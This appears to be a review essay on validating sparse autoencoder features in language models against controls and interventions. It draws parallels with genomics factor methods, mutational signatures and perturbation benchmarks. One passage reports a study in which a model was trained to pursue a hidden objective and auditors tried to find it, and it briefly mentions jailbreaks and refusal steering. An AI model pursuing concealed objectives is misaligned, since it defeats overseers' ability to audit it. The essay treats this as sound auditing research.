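Features can still be meaningful when the decoder is frozen, because the encoder learns when to turn each one on. It does this with some 170 million weights and the activations of a fully trained language model. Interpretability and probing scores depend only on when features are active, so they test the trained encoder. The decoder's random directions also carry some information about the data, because Korznikov and colleagues drew them to match the covariance of real activations. This raised the explained variance from 0.43 to 0.57.

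The soft-frozen decoder has even more freedom. A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees, to

$$w = 0.8\,w_0 + 0.6\,u$$

where $w_0$ is the random start and $u$ is any perpendicular direction that training chooses. The result has a cosine of 0.6 with $u$. Two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a soft-frozen direction can point towards a real feature about 30 times more closely than chance. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the constraint makes it practically impossible to reach a given true direction, which is correct. But a feature can be useful for editing without reaching it. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, which still allows a cosine of 0.31 with a chosen direction, the editing score fell only to 0.68.

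The frozen encoder is the closest equivalent of a random gene set, because each of its features is a random projection of real activations. About 30% of these features still scored above 0.7 for interpretability. For probing, the researcher picks the best of more than 70,000 features for each concept, so some random projection will correlate with almost any concept by luck.

A separate problem with the editing scores is that an edit that does nothing gets about 0.5. Each score averages two numbers, one for changing the intended fact and one for leaving the others unchanged, and such an edit gets about 0 on the first and 1 on the second. On layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, trained SAEs scored about 0.53 and the baselines between 0.48 and 0.52. One baseline that had failed completely, explaining no variance and probing at chance, still scored 0.485. The similarity between trained and random SAEs on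 that layer therefore shows mainly that none of them could edit the facts. The result on Gemma's layer 12, where the trained SAE reached 0.72, is more informative.

### Which scores separate trained from untrained SAEs?

Some scores pass such a control. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas et al., 2026) compared trained SAEs with an untrained one and with random activations. It used two vision models and photographs of birds and everyday scenes in which people had labelled attributes and objects.

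Three existing scores did poorly. One, which measures whether the images that activate a feature resemble each other, hardly changed between trained and untrained SAEs. Another separated them on the everyday scenes but not on the birds. The third, which measures whether images that are neighbours in the original model remain neighbours in the SAE, was higher for the untrained SAE than for trained ones. This is unsurprising because random projections tend to preserve distances, but it makes the score a poor measure of interpretability.

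Two new scores passed. The first finds the feature, or small group of features, whose activations best match each human label. The second uses pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as a bird with a plain belly and an edited copy with a striped one. It checks whether the features matched to "striped belly" turn on and those matched to "plain belly" turn off. This score dropped almost to zero for the untrained SAE. Only the belly changes between the two images, so a feature that matched the label through an accidental correlation would not be expected to respond to the edit.

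Untrained SAEs' matching scores rose with dictionary size, again because having more random features makes a chance match more likely. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the untrained score from the trained one. Even so, matching continued to improve in large TopK dictionaries on the bird images while the response to edits got much worse. A fully untrained SAE is also easier to beat than one with a frozen decoder, so it would be worth running both scores on Korznikov and colleagues' baselines.

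Chanin used training as a control, since a score of SAE quality should generally rise as the SAE learns. Two scores in SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests, fell during training when researchers set them to switch off 500 features at a time, so they ranked a barely trained SAE above a finished one. The most reliable score Chanin tested was a version of probing with 113 datasets, but even that separated variants of the same type of SAE poorly.

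### Building a control that isolates the claim

Each control removes one thing and leaves the rest in place, so it can test only a claim about the thing it removes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes this point about random networks. Randomizing every layer, randomizing one block of layers, and using a partly trained model are different null hypotheses. The same holds for genes and for the parts of an SAE:

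| Claim | Control |
|---|---|
| These genes predict survival better than other genes | Random gene sets of the same size |
| They do so for reasons other than cell division | Random sets equally correlated with meta-PCNA |
| A feature reflects what the network learned | The same SAE procedure on a randomized network |
| SAE training found useful directions | A frozen decoder |
| SAE training found when features should be on | A frozen encoder |
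| Each direction belongs with its activations | Directions shuffled among the features |

The last control, one of those Chanin built, shuffles the directions. This would leave an interpretability score unchanged, since the score doesn't use the directions, but it should make any attempt at editing fail. A researcher who claims that a feature both detects and controls a behaviour needs a control that breaks the connection between the two.

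The control must also go through the same selection as the real factor. If a researcher searches 70,000 features for the one that best predicts deception, the fair comparison is with the best of 70,000 random features, because an average random feature would be far too easy to beat. For the same reason, researchers need to compare an individual feature's score with the whole distribution of control scores, since two dictionaries can have the same average score while only one contains features for abstract concepts.

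When researchers already know about a shared signal, they can control for it. As a counterpart to the meta-PCNA adjustment, they could predict each SAE feature's activation from the current token alone, then test the feature's description only on the part of the activation that the token doesn't predict. A feature for the word "bank" would then lose nearly all of its score, while a feature for financial topics would keep much of it, because it should be on for "bank" in an article about loans and off in one about rivers. Removing single-token features from the dictionary would be simpler, but other features can depend partly on the token, so this might not be enough, just as deleting cell-cycle genes was not enough.

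A test also needs a positive control, a factor known to be real that ought to pass. Chanin built one for artificial data, an ideal SAE with the true directions and activations. No such SAE exists for real activations, but researchers can at least include a direction learned from labelled examples and an edit that does nothing. If the labelled direction scores no better than the edit that does nothing, as may have been the case on Llama's layer 16, researchers can learn nothing about either trained or random SAEs from a tie between them.

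## Do interventions confirm what a factor was said to mean?

A factor can recur in new data, outperform its controls and still have the wrong name. A stricter test is to change the supposed cause and check whether the factor responds as we would expect from its name. For example, if a metagene represents the genes that one regulator controls, deleting that regulator from the cell should change the metagene's usage.

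### Deleting regulators in bacteria

The clearest tests come from *E. coli*. Proteins called transcription factors control most of its genes by binding to DNA near a gene and raising or lowering its expression. More than 75% of the genes are known targets of at most two transcription factors. *The Escherichia coli transcriptome mostly consists of independently regulated modules* (Sastry, Gao and colleagues, 2019) ran ICA on 278 samples from a single laboratory and found 92 factors. It then compared the genes with large weights in each factor to a database of more than 7,000 regulatory interactions from earlier experiments. Sixty-one factors matched known regulators, and on average 78% of the genes in these factors were known targets.

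That is an enrichment test, so it shows only that the names are plausible. The team therefore mapped where two of the regulators, MetJ and CysB, bind to DNA. MetJ bound next to all 17 genes in its factor, although the database had listed only 11 of them as targets. CysB bound next to all but one of the genes in its two factors. The database also listed 11 other targets of the two regulators that were missing from the factors, and the experiment found no binding near nine of them. In these two cases, ICA seems to have described the regulators' targets better than the database did.

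The team also grew the bacteria in ten new media, chosen to activate 20 regulators, and 15 of the 20 predicted responses occurred. This is a good result, but the ICA fit seems to have included the new samples. Seven of the media activated two regulators at once, and in two of those cases ICA returned one merged factor instead of two. A cleaner test would fix the factors before calculating their usages in the new samples. The software described in *The iModulon framework* can do this.

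The most informative result was a failed prediction about PurR, which represses genes for making nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. Two factors were named PurR-1 and PurR-2 because an enrichment test showed that they overlapped strongly with PurR's known targets. Adding adenine, which activates PurR, lowered the usage of both factors, as expected. But deleting the *purR* gene raised only the usage of PurR-1 and left PurR-2 unchanged, which contradicted the name PurR-2 despite the earlier evidence for it. Sastry and colleagues think that a different mechanism, which responds to the nucleotide UTP, probably controls PurR-2.

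Spontaneous mutations can serve as similar tests. One dataset in the later five-dataset comparison by Sastry and colleagues contained 24 strains that had evolved antibiotic resistance. A factor named after the regulators MarA and Rob was highly active in every strain with a mutation in *rob* or in either of two genes that normally hold these regulators back. Sequencing had identified the mutations independently of ICA.

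### Direct and indirect effects

Deleting a regulator changes the expression of many genes that it doesn't control directly. In *Elucidation of Regulatory Modes for Five Two-Component Systems in Escherichia coli*, Choudhary, Kleinmanns and colleagues (2020) deleted five regulators one at a time and mapped where each binds. In bacteria stressed with ethanol, deleting BaeR changed the expression of 328 genes, but BaeR bound next to only nine of them. Deleting CpxR also changed the expression of 194 of those 328 genes, so much of the response was not specific to either regulator.

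All three genes in the BaeR factor were direct targets, so the factor was far more specific than the list of genes whose expression changed after the deletion. However, it missed six other direct targets. The CpxR factors were less specific, since CpxR bound next to only five of the 16 genes they contained together.

The test is also circular, because the BaeR factor appeared only after Choudhary and colleagues had added their new samples, including the deletion strains, to the older data. A deletion can also produce a factor of its own. When Sastry's team included samples from a study that had deleted ten poorly understood regulators, two of the new factors each consisted mainly of a single deleted gene. Bajpe, Shin and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *The transcriptional regulatory network of the Escherichia coli MG1655 reference strain* by using 584 samples from unmodified bacteria.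 They linked 77 of their 115 factors to known regulators, and found that including modified strains changes which genes belong to a factor. Deletion samples are therefore more useful for testing factors than for fitting them.

A factor's name can also describe what its genes do correctly but misidentify what controls them. In the PurR-1 factor, *ydhC*, a gene of unknown function, had a negative weight, so it became more active when the genes for making purines (such as adenine) became less active. Sastry's team guessed that it encoded a pump that moves purines out of the cell. In *Identification of a transcription factor, PunR* (2021), Rodionova, Gao and colleagues found that bacteria without *ydhC* could grow on ammonium but not when adenosine, a purine compound, was their only source of nitrogen. They concluded that the protein instead brings purines into the cell.

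The gene's activator also turned out to be a different protein, named PunR. Deleting PunR reduced the expression of *ydhC* about sixfold and did not change the expression of any other gene. *Gene Dispensability in Escherichia coli Grown in Thirty Different Carbon Environments* also reports slow growth on adenosine without *ydhC*, but interprets the YdhC protein as an exporter. The factor correctly suggested that *ydhC* has a role in purine transport, but genes can share a factor because they respond to the same conditions, even if they have different regulators.

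### Mutational signatures

Some of the best experimental tests of NMF factors come from cancer mutations, not gene expression. Sunlight, tobacco smoke and faulty DNA repair each tend to cause particular kinds of mutation. To find these patterns, researchers count each tumour's mutations by type. There are six kinds of single-letter substitution, and the DNA letter on each side can be any of four, which gives $6 \times 4 \times 4 = 96$ types.

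The result is a table with 96 rows and one column per tumour. NMF suits it because counts can't be negative and mutations from different processes add up. The counterpart of a metagene is a mutational signature, which gives the proportion of each mutation type among the mutations one process causes. The usage is the number of mutations the process contributed to a tumour. According to *Dissection of Cancer Mutational Signatures with Individual Components of Cigarette Smoking*, Alexandrov and colleagues found more than 20 signatures in 2013, and the catalogue has since grown to 60 for single-letter substitutions. The reference version, COSMIC's *Human Cancer Signatures*, comes mostly from 2,780 whole cancer genomes.

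Signatures are unusually easy to test because a laboratory can produce one without any factorization. *A Compendium of Mutational Signatures of Environmental Agents* (Kucab, Zou et al., 2019) exposed human stem cells to 79 known or suspected causes of cancer, usually at a dose that killed about half the cells. Each surviving cell had its own mutations, so the team grew new cultures from single cells and sequenced 324 of them. To isolate each agent's signature, they removed the mutations that the original cells already had, then subtracted the average pattern of the untreated cultures, which had acquired about 245 substitutions each.

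Forty-one agents produced a mutational signature. The signature from simulated sunlight had a cosine similarity of 0.94 to the one found in skin cancers. For aristolochic acid, a plant toxin that causes urinary tract cancers, the similarity to the tumour signature was 0.99. Several chemicals of a type found in tobacco smoke produced signatures with similarities of 0.84 to 0.95 to the signature of smokers' lung cancers.

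Signatures have no negative entries, so even unrelated ones overlap, and these cosines have a higher baseline than those between SAE directions. For example, two lists of 96 random numbers drawn from an exponential distribution have a cosine of about 0.5. A cosine of 0.99 is therefore very convincing, but 0.85 leaves more room for doubt.

Even a close match shows only that an agent can cause a signature. Dibenzo[*a,l*]pyrene, a chemical related to those in tobacco smoke, also produced a signature similar to that of aristolochic acid, probably because both damage the same DNA base. Kucab and colleagues don't conclude that the patients had been exposed to this chemical. Deciding between two such causes also requires the patients' histories.

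A mismatch is also hard to interpret. Doctors had linked Signature 11 to temozolomide, a chemotherapy drug, because the signature appears in brain tumours treated with the drug. In stem cells, temozolomide produced a different pattern. The link may be wrong, or stem cells may repair this kind of damage differently from tumours.

Zou, Koh and colleagues (2020), in *Dissecting mutational mechanisms underpinning signatures caused by replication errors*, tested causes inside the cell instead. The final version appeared in 2021 as *A systematic CRISPR screen defines mutational mechanisms underpinning signatures*. They deleted 42 genes involved in copying or repairing DNA, plus one unrelated gene as a control, and grew the cells for 15 days without adding anything that damages DNA. They then sequenced 173 cultures grown from single cells. Nine deletions produced a clear signature.

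One of the nine genes was *OGG1*, whose protein removes an oxidized form of the DNA letter G. Cells without it acquired a pattern similar to Signature 18, which researchers had already suspected came from oxidation. Deleting *MLH1*, *MSH2* and *MSH6*, which help correct copying errors, gave nearly identical signatures, but deleting *PMS2*, from the same repair pathway, gave a different one. The same difference appeared in cells from patients with inherited defects in this pathway.

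Other similarities did not establish what causes a signature. Deleting *UNG* gave a signature with a cosine similarity of 0.88 to Signature 30, but earlier experiments had linked Signature 30 to another repair gene, *NTHL1*. Deleting *EXO1* or *RNF168* gave patterns similar to Signature 5. Zou and colleagues speculate that Signature 5 has several sources, and COSMIC still lists its cause as unknown.

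Some signatures may not come from the tumour. COSMIC warns that errors in sequencing and analysis also produce signatures, and it keeps suspected artefacts in its catalogue, labelled as such. Its *Mutational Signatures* (2025) lists Signature 48 as a possible sequencing artefact because it appeared in samples that researchers later excluded for poor data quality.

| Signature | Experimental evidence | Current interpretation |
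|---|---|---|
| Ultraviolet light | Simulated sunlight, cosine 0.94 | Cause confirmed |
| 22 | Aristolochic acid, 0.99 | Cause confirmed |
| 4 | Several smoke-related chemicals, 0.84–0.95 | Tobacco smoke, but the share of each chemical is unclear |
| 18 | Similar pattern after deleting *OGG1* | Oxidative damage |
| 30 | *UNG* deletion, 0.88 | More likely loss of *NTHL1* |
| 11 | Temozolomide gave a different pattern | Link to the drug not reproduced in stem cells |
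| 5 | *EXO1* and *RNF168* deletions, 0.89–0.90 | Unknown |
| 48 | None | Possible sequencing artefact |

### Silencing many genes in human cells

The closest equivalent for gene expression in human cells is to silence many genes in one experiment and measure how silencing each one changes the programs. Gavin Schnitzler and colleagues did this in *Convergence of coronary artery disease genes onto endothelial cell programs* (2024). Genetic studies have linked hundreds of places in human DNA to coronary artery disease, but they usually don't show which gene is responsible or what it does.

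Schnitzler's team silenced more than 2,000 genes near disease-linked places in the genome, using endothelial cells, which line blood vessels. They sequenced each cell's RNA, along with a tag that identified the silenced gene. Consensus NMF split the cells' expression into programs, and the team used the tags to find which genes, when silenced, raised or lowered each program's usage. Forty-three of the disease-linked places converged on one signalling pathway, which biologists already knew from a rare disease of blood vessels in the brain. The experiment also suggested that *TLNRD1* was a previously unknown member of the pathway, and further experiments confirmed that it affects how endothelial cells behave.

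NMF didn't use the tags, so it could not have shaped the programs to fit them. But it was fitted to data that included the cells with silenced genes, so silencing a gene could create its own program if the effect was large, much as the deletion strains helped to create the BaeR factor. One could check this by fitting the programs to cells with one set of silenced genes and testing them on cells with a different set.

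Silencing a convincing regulator should also affect its program more than silencing most other genes does. If silencing many different genes slows cell division, the cell division program will respond to all of them, and each would look like its regulator.

In 2025, Mineto Ota and colleagues combined gene-silencing data with the effects of naturally damaged genes in people to trace how genes influence three blood traits through programs. The data from people can test a program outside the cells used to define it. If silencing a gene in the laboratory raises the activity of a program that increases a trait, people with a damaged copy of that gene should tend to have more of the trait.

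### How to edit an SAE feature

Researchers first run the SAE on an activation vector $x$ to get the feature activations $z$. To ablate feature $i$, they subtract its contribution from the vector,

$$x' = x - z_i d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the feature's decoder direction, and let the model continue from $x'$. They could also replace $x$ with the SAE's edited reconstruction, but the output would then change partly because of reconstruction errors. Subtracting from the original vector avoids this.

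To amplify a feature, they raise its activation to a chosen value $c$:

$$x' = x + (c - z_i)\, d_i$$

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic held the activation of a Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet at ten times its normal maximum, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

To edit one attribute, they choose a set $S$ of features and give them the values they have on another input:

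$$x' = x + \sum_{i \in S} \left(z_i^{\text{other}} - z_i\right) d_i$$

For example, researchers might replace the values of Paris's country features with Tokyo's. If the features represent only the country, the model should place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language.

The evidence that such edits work is mixed. Joshi and colleagues cite research in which a direction predicted a concept accurately, but adding it did not reliably change the model's behaviour. They also cite an ablation result that did not hold on a different kind of prompt. Even a successful edit is weak evidence that training found special directions, as Korznikov and colleagues' soft-frozen decoder showed.

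A more convincing experiment used people's interpretations of features to decide which ones to ablate. In 2024, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using biographies in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. The classifier learned to rely partly on gender. The researchers inspected the SAE features that influenced it and ablated those that seemed to concern gender. The classifier became much better at recognizing professions in a balanced set of biographies. This tests the interpretations as a group, because the researchers used them to choose the features and measured success with labels independent of the SAE.

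### Why an effect doesn't prove a name

Most ablations don't test the name in this way. Suppose $f$ is a score for some behaviour, such as how likely the model is to refuse a request. If we add a small multiple $\alpha$ of a direction $d$ to the activations, the score changes by approximately

$$\Delta f \approx \alpha\, \nabla f \cdot d$$

where $\nabla f$ is the direction in activation space that raises the score fastest. Any direction that is not perpendicular to $\nabla f$ therefore has some effect, and a large enough $\alpha$ can make that effect noticeable.

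Suppose a model has one direction for refusing and a perpendicular one for medical topics, and an SAE has learned a feature halfway between them. A researcher reads some of the feature's activating texts and names it "refusal". Amplifying the feature by $\alpha$ moves the activations by $0.71\alpha$ towards refusal, so the model refuses more often. Ablating it makes refusals less likely. Both results are consistent with the name, although half of what the feature represents is medical topics. The researcher would discover this only by also checking whether the edits change how much the model talks about medicine.

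The bacterial experiments avoid this problem because biologists knew the *purR* gene before anyone ran ICA. The name "PurR-2" therefore implied a prediction about something outside the factorization, and the prediction failed. If biologists had instead been able to turn down the PurR-2 factor directly, the expression of its genes would have fallen and the bacteria might have grown more slowly. The biologists would have seen a clear effect even though the name was wrong.

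The earlier table of three genes and two samples shows the same difference. Subtracting a program from the table always gives a result consistent with the factorization that produced the program, so it can't be used to test which factorization is right. A drug that shuts off the real program can, because its effect doesn't depend on how we factorized the table.

An SAE ablation is more informative than this kind of subtraction because the network goes on to compute the effects of the edit. It can therefore show that a direction affects the output, which a test of what activates the feature cannot. But a name like "refusal" usually implies both that requests the model should refuse activate the feature and that the feature makes the model refuse, and the ablation tests only the second. Deleting a regulator tests what controls a factor but not what the factor does for the cell, so the two fields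 have tended to test different halves of what a name implies.

Joshi and colleagues make a similar point with three levels of evidence. If activations predict refusal, a researcher can say that refusal is decodable from them. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher can claim that effect for the prompts tested, but not that this is *the* refusal mechanism or that the intervention will work on new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The highest level covers claims about what would have happened on one particular prompt under a different intervention, which they consider largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic when the edit can be specified exactly, because researchers can run the same network on the same prompt with and without the edit, which biologists can't do with a cell.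 It is still uncertain whether the edit changed the concept it was named for and nothing else.

### Unnatural activations

An edit can also put the network in a state that no real input would produce, for example by setting a feature to ten times its normal maximum. Later layers never received such a vector in training, so their response may reveal little about what the feature normally does. Ablation can have the same problem. If a "labrador" feature always occurs with a "dog" feature, removing only "dog" creates a combination that the model has never processed.

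Laboratory experiments have a similar problem, because an unnatural dose can reproduce the main pattern and still miss part of the process. Kucab and colleagues used about eight seconds of simulated sunlight. This reproduced the signature of skin cancers, but not the tendency of real ultraviolet damage to leave more mutations on one strand of a gene's DNA than the other. They attribute the missing strand difference to the short exposure.

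When intervening on an SAE feature, a good precaution is to set it only to values it takes on real inputs, and to check whether the effect grows steadily with the value. If the effect appears only when the feature is far above its normal range, the intervention may only have disrupted the model. Researchers should also add a random vector of the same length as a control, since disrupting a model can change its behaviour even if the vector's direction has no meaning.

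The absence of an effect can also mislead. In Zou and colleagues' experiment, 33 of the 42 gene deletions left no clear signature, but those genes may still have a role in repair. Other genes may have compensated, or the effect may have been too small to meet the experiment's strict criteria. Neural networks can compensate too. In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues found that when they removed one layer's contribution, later layers often made up for part of the loss.

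### Interventions that don't depend on the dictionary

To test a feature's name as biologists tested PurR-2, a researcher needs to change something whose meaning doesn't come from the SAE. The simplest choice is the input. If a feature is supposed to represent sarcasm, it should turn on when someone rewrites a sincere sentence to be sarcastic and changes as little else as possible. Klotz and colleagues ran this kind of test with edited photographs of birds, and their untrained SAE failed it almost completely.

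Such pairs have to separate the concepts. Joshi and colleagues describe a type of SAE that learns from pairs of inputs and can provably recover the concepts that vary between them. But if sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, the SAE can't separate them. Growth media that activate two regulators at once carry the same risk, although ICA merged the two effects in only two of seven cases.

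A researcher can also remove a part of the network whose function is known from other experiments, which is closer to deleting a regulator. For example, some attention heads detect that a passage is repeating and copy what came next the first time. If a feature named "repeated text" depends on these heads, it should turn off when the researcher disables them. As with BaeR, many other features would probably change too, so the researcher needs a way to identify direct effects.

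A network provides an unusually good one. The vector $x$ between layers is the sum of the outputs $o_c$ of all the earlier components, so the encoder's input to feature $i$ can be divided exactly among them:

$$e_i \cdot x = \sum_c e_i \cdot o_c$$

Here $e_i$ is the feature's row of the encoder matrix $E$. Each term measures how much one component directly activates or suppresses the feature. The terms are the counterpart of a map of where a regulator binds, but they are quantitative and have no measurement noise. A component that affects the feature only through other components has a small term but a large effect when disabled.

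The nearest equivalent of exposing cells to a known carcinogen is to train a behaviour into the model on purpose. The researchers then know the cause and can test whether someone who doesn't know it would find it with an SAE. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to identify it. Three succeeded, using SAEs among other techniques, but they could also search the training data, so their success doesn't show how much the SAEs contributed. A stricter test would give one team only the SAE and another only an SAE trained on the model before it learned the objective. If both teams named the same objective, its name could not have come from a feature that the training had created.

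## Do the factors beat simpler methods?

A factor can pass all these tests and still not be worth computing if a simpler method does the same job better. Researchers use factors both to find things they weren't looking for and to answer questions they already have. When they already have a question, they can often collect labelled examples and train a supervised method instead. A supervised method can't replace factors for finding the unexpected, because someone has to choose the labels first.

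Way and colleagues found their best factor for sex in a model with 200 factors. But if a biologist wants to know how gene expression differs between men and women and already has samples labeled by sex, they advise using differential expression analysis instead, which compares each gene between the two groups.

### Finding groups of genes

The main alternative to factorization in genomics is clustering, which groups genes whose expression rises and falls together across all samples. In *A comprehensive evaluation of module detection methods for gene expression data* (2018), Saelens, Cannoodt and Saeys compared 42 ways of grouping genes on nine datasets from *E. coli*, yeast, humans and simulated cells. They derived reference groups from known networks of regulators and target genes, then measured how much better each method's results matched these groups than they matched shuffled versions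 of them. They also tuned each method's settings on one dataset and scored it on another, so that a method couldn't win just because its settings suited the test data.

Factorization did best overall. The top methods were all versions of ICA, and PCA came last of the five factorization methods, which did not include NMF. Factorization can put one gene in several groups, which most clustering methods can't, but that doesn't fully explain its advantage, because it also did better when the known groups didn't overlap. Methods that look for genes varying together in only some of the samples, or that also try to model the regulators, did no better than clustering, although in theory they should have.

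This is good evidence for the first use of factors, since the factorizations formed their groups without access to the known regulators. The evidence is weaker for human cells, where all the methods generally scored no better than chance. Saelens and colleagues attribute this to false links in the reference networks, so for the human datasets they used a different score, based on whether each regulator's targets were concentrated in at least one group.

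### Predicting what a gene perturbation does

Biologists want to predict how a cell's expression changes when they silence or activate a gene, because they can't test every combination in the lab. Past experiments provide known answers to train on, so simple supervised methods can compete.

In 2023, *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* reported that GEARS, a deep learning model, outperformed the alternatives. For perturbations of single genes, the alternatives were an older deep learning model called CPA, a baseline that predicted no change, and a baseline that spread the effect through an inferred network of regulators. Researchers later pretrained models on data from millions of cells, hoping the models would learn general relationships between genes.

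Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five such pretrained models, along with GEARS and CPA. Their first dataset came from cells in which experimenters had activated 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes together. The models trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the other half. The baseline used only the single genes. It predicted the expression vector for a pair as

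$$\hat{y}_{AB} = y_A + y_B - y_0$$

where $y_0$ is expression in untreated cells and all values are logarithms. If activating gene A raises a third gene by 1 and activating gene B raises it by 0.5, the prediction for the pair is a rise of 1.5. Every deep model had a substantially larger error than this sum.

The sum is hard to beat because it is usually about right. Among 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene, only 5,035 (4%) differed detectably from the sum. A more complex model would be most useful for finding those exceptions, but none of the deep models found them better than a baseline that always predicts no change. That baseline differs from the sum wherever the single effects are large, so it correctly identifies some exceptions where two strong effects partly cancel or overlap. It can never find a pair whose joint effect exceeds the sum. The deep models rarely predicted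 such pairs, and were correct even less often.

The second test was to predict the effects of perturbing genes that the models had never seen perturbed. One baseline always predicted the average expression over the training perturbations. Another was a linear model:

$$Y \approx G W P^{\top} + b$$

Here $Y$ has a row for each measured gene and a column for each perturbation. The matrix $G$ describes each measured gene with ten numbers, $P$ does the same for each perturbed gene, $W$ connects $G$ and $P$, and $b$ is the average. None of the deep models consistently beat either baseline.

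The linear model gets $G$ and $P$ from PCA, so it is a factor model. The version that took $P$ from PCA of a separate dataset of perturbation experiments performed best of all the methods. Gene representations taken from the models pretrained on millions of cells were only slightly better than random ones. The result therefore doesn't count against factors, since ten linear factors from relevant experiments were more useful than representations learned from millions of less relevant cells.

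Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used only four datasets, all from cancer cell lines, but others have reached similar conclusions. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) found a simple baseline that outperformed the leading deep models. *Systema* (2025) used ten datasets and found that averages performed about as well as CPA, GEARS and the pretrained scGPT.

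The dispute continued in 2026. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reports that a simple method again did well, this time at predicting how a new group of cells responds to a known stimulus. But the review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* cites three newer benchmarks in which pretrained models do better on some measures, and concludes that "the jury is still out". It recommends choosing the measure to suit the intended application. That is sensible, but a measure deserves some suspicion if it was chosen after simple methods had already done better on the usual ones.

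### Detecting a known concept

SAE researchers have run their own comparisons. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. They trained some classifiers on a language model's activations and others on the 16 or 128 SAE features that differed most between the two classes.

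With 113 tasks and many SAEs, some SAE classifier will do best on some task by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore simulated a practitioner who tries several methods, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and applies it to new examples. They measured how much this practitioner gained from having SAE classifiers in addition to five ordinary methods. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance was slightly lower than with the ordinary methods alone.

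They had expected SAEs to help more when data were scarce or unbalanced, or when some labels were wrong, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful features is less likely to learn accidental patterns. SAEs gave no meaningful improvement in any of these cases. SAE classifiers also often did worse than ordinary ones when the test texts were of a different kind from the training texts. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences almost perfectly, scoring 0.99, where 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.64 on sentences translated into French because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all.

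An earlier study at Anthropic had found a small advantage for SAEs, but its SAE classifiers used each feature's maximum over the whole text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, their SAE classifiers won on 19.6% of tasks instead of 2.2%, but the competing classifier still used only the last token. When they added a competing classifier that learned which tokens to attend to, the SAEs' share of wins fell to 8.7%. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, an informal account of the project, reports that the researchers were repeatedly encouraged by results for SAEs that disappeared when they looked hard for a better baseline.

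In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result on one task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Some of the test requests were disguised in ways absent from the training data. An ordinary linear classifier was almost perfect, even on these new disguises. No single SAE feature could fit the training data. About 20 features together could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear classifier on the new disguises. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap.

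Part of the problem was that the SAE's reconstructions lacked some useful information, since a linear classifier trained on them also did worse on the new data than one trained on the original activations. After these results and those of other groups, the team gave SAE research a lower priority and speculated that the field had over-invested in it.

### What does a lost comparison prove?

An SAE computes its features from the activations, so the features contain no information that the activations lack. With enough labelled data, a good classifier trained on the activations should therefore do at least as well as one trained on the features. SAE features can help only by making the right rule easier to learn, as both teams had hoped they would.

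Sam Marks, who led the experiment that removed gender from a classifier of professions, disputed the conclusion in an online discussion of the DeepMind results. Marks thinks that even an SAE with perfectly understandable features and none missing might not produce classifiers that generalize much better. In that case, the experiment tests whether classifiers should depend on a few concepts, not whether SAEs find the right ones. Smith and colleagues partly agree that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts for the model, and they became less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat simpler methods.

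However, one of the DeepMind researchers replied that he would have accepted a result slightly below the linear classifier's, and that the problem was the large gap. He seems right about usefulness, since a safety team that needs to detect harmful requests should use the linear classifier regardless of why the SAE failed. It is less clear what the gap implies about whether the SAE describes the model correctly.

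### Steering towards a known concept

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting concepts and for steering, which means making a model include a given concept in its answers. To score steering, a language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on fluency, on following the user's instruction, and on including the concept. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that included the concept but ignored the instruction got zero. SAEs did worse than several simple methods at detection, and at steering they did worse than both finetuning and asking for the concept in the prompt.

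Prompting is a hard baseline to beat, since developers train these models to follow instructions. The SAEs' results also depended on the quality of their labels. AxBench used existing descriptions from Neuronpedia, and a feature with a wrong description will steer the model towards the wrong concept.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the descriptions with the topic tags that users give their questions on 11 Stack Exchange forums. For each SAE feature, they calculated the share of a post's tokens on which it was active, and looked for a tag that this share predicted well. They dropped rare tags and features that seemed to have little effect on the model's output, then kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs. They also chose a separate steering strength for each pair, whereas they say AxBench used one strength for all features.

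On Gemma-2-9B, SAE features chosen this way steered far better than SAE features did in AxBench. For several forums they matched AxBench's score for LoRA, which finetunes a model by training a small number of added weights. They still scored below prompting. Removing the check on a feature's effect on the output made little difference, so features chosen only for matching a tag usually also pushed the model towards that topic.

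This is a real improvement, but "on par with LoRA" overstates it. The LoRA score comes from AxBench's original concepts, not from the new tags. Prompting also scored higher with the tags than with the Neuronpedia descriptions, which suggests that the tags are easier concepts and that LoRA might have scored higher on them too. Jørgensen and Hansen answer that the SAE nearly caught up with prompting on the rating for including the concept, so easier labels can't explain all of the improvement.

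AxBench also starts with a concept and measures how well each method can produce it, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen start with many tags and keep the 50 pairs that match best. Someone who wants to steer towards a particular topic may find that it isn't among those 50. Their method also needs labelled posts, so it gives up an SAE's advantage of not needing labels. With the same posts, a researcher could subtract the average activations of posts without a tag from those of posts with it, and steer in that direction. Testing this on the same tags would be a fairer comparison than reusing the old LoRA score.

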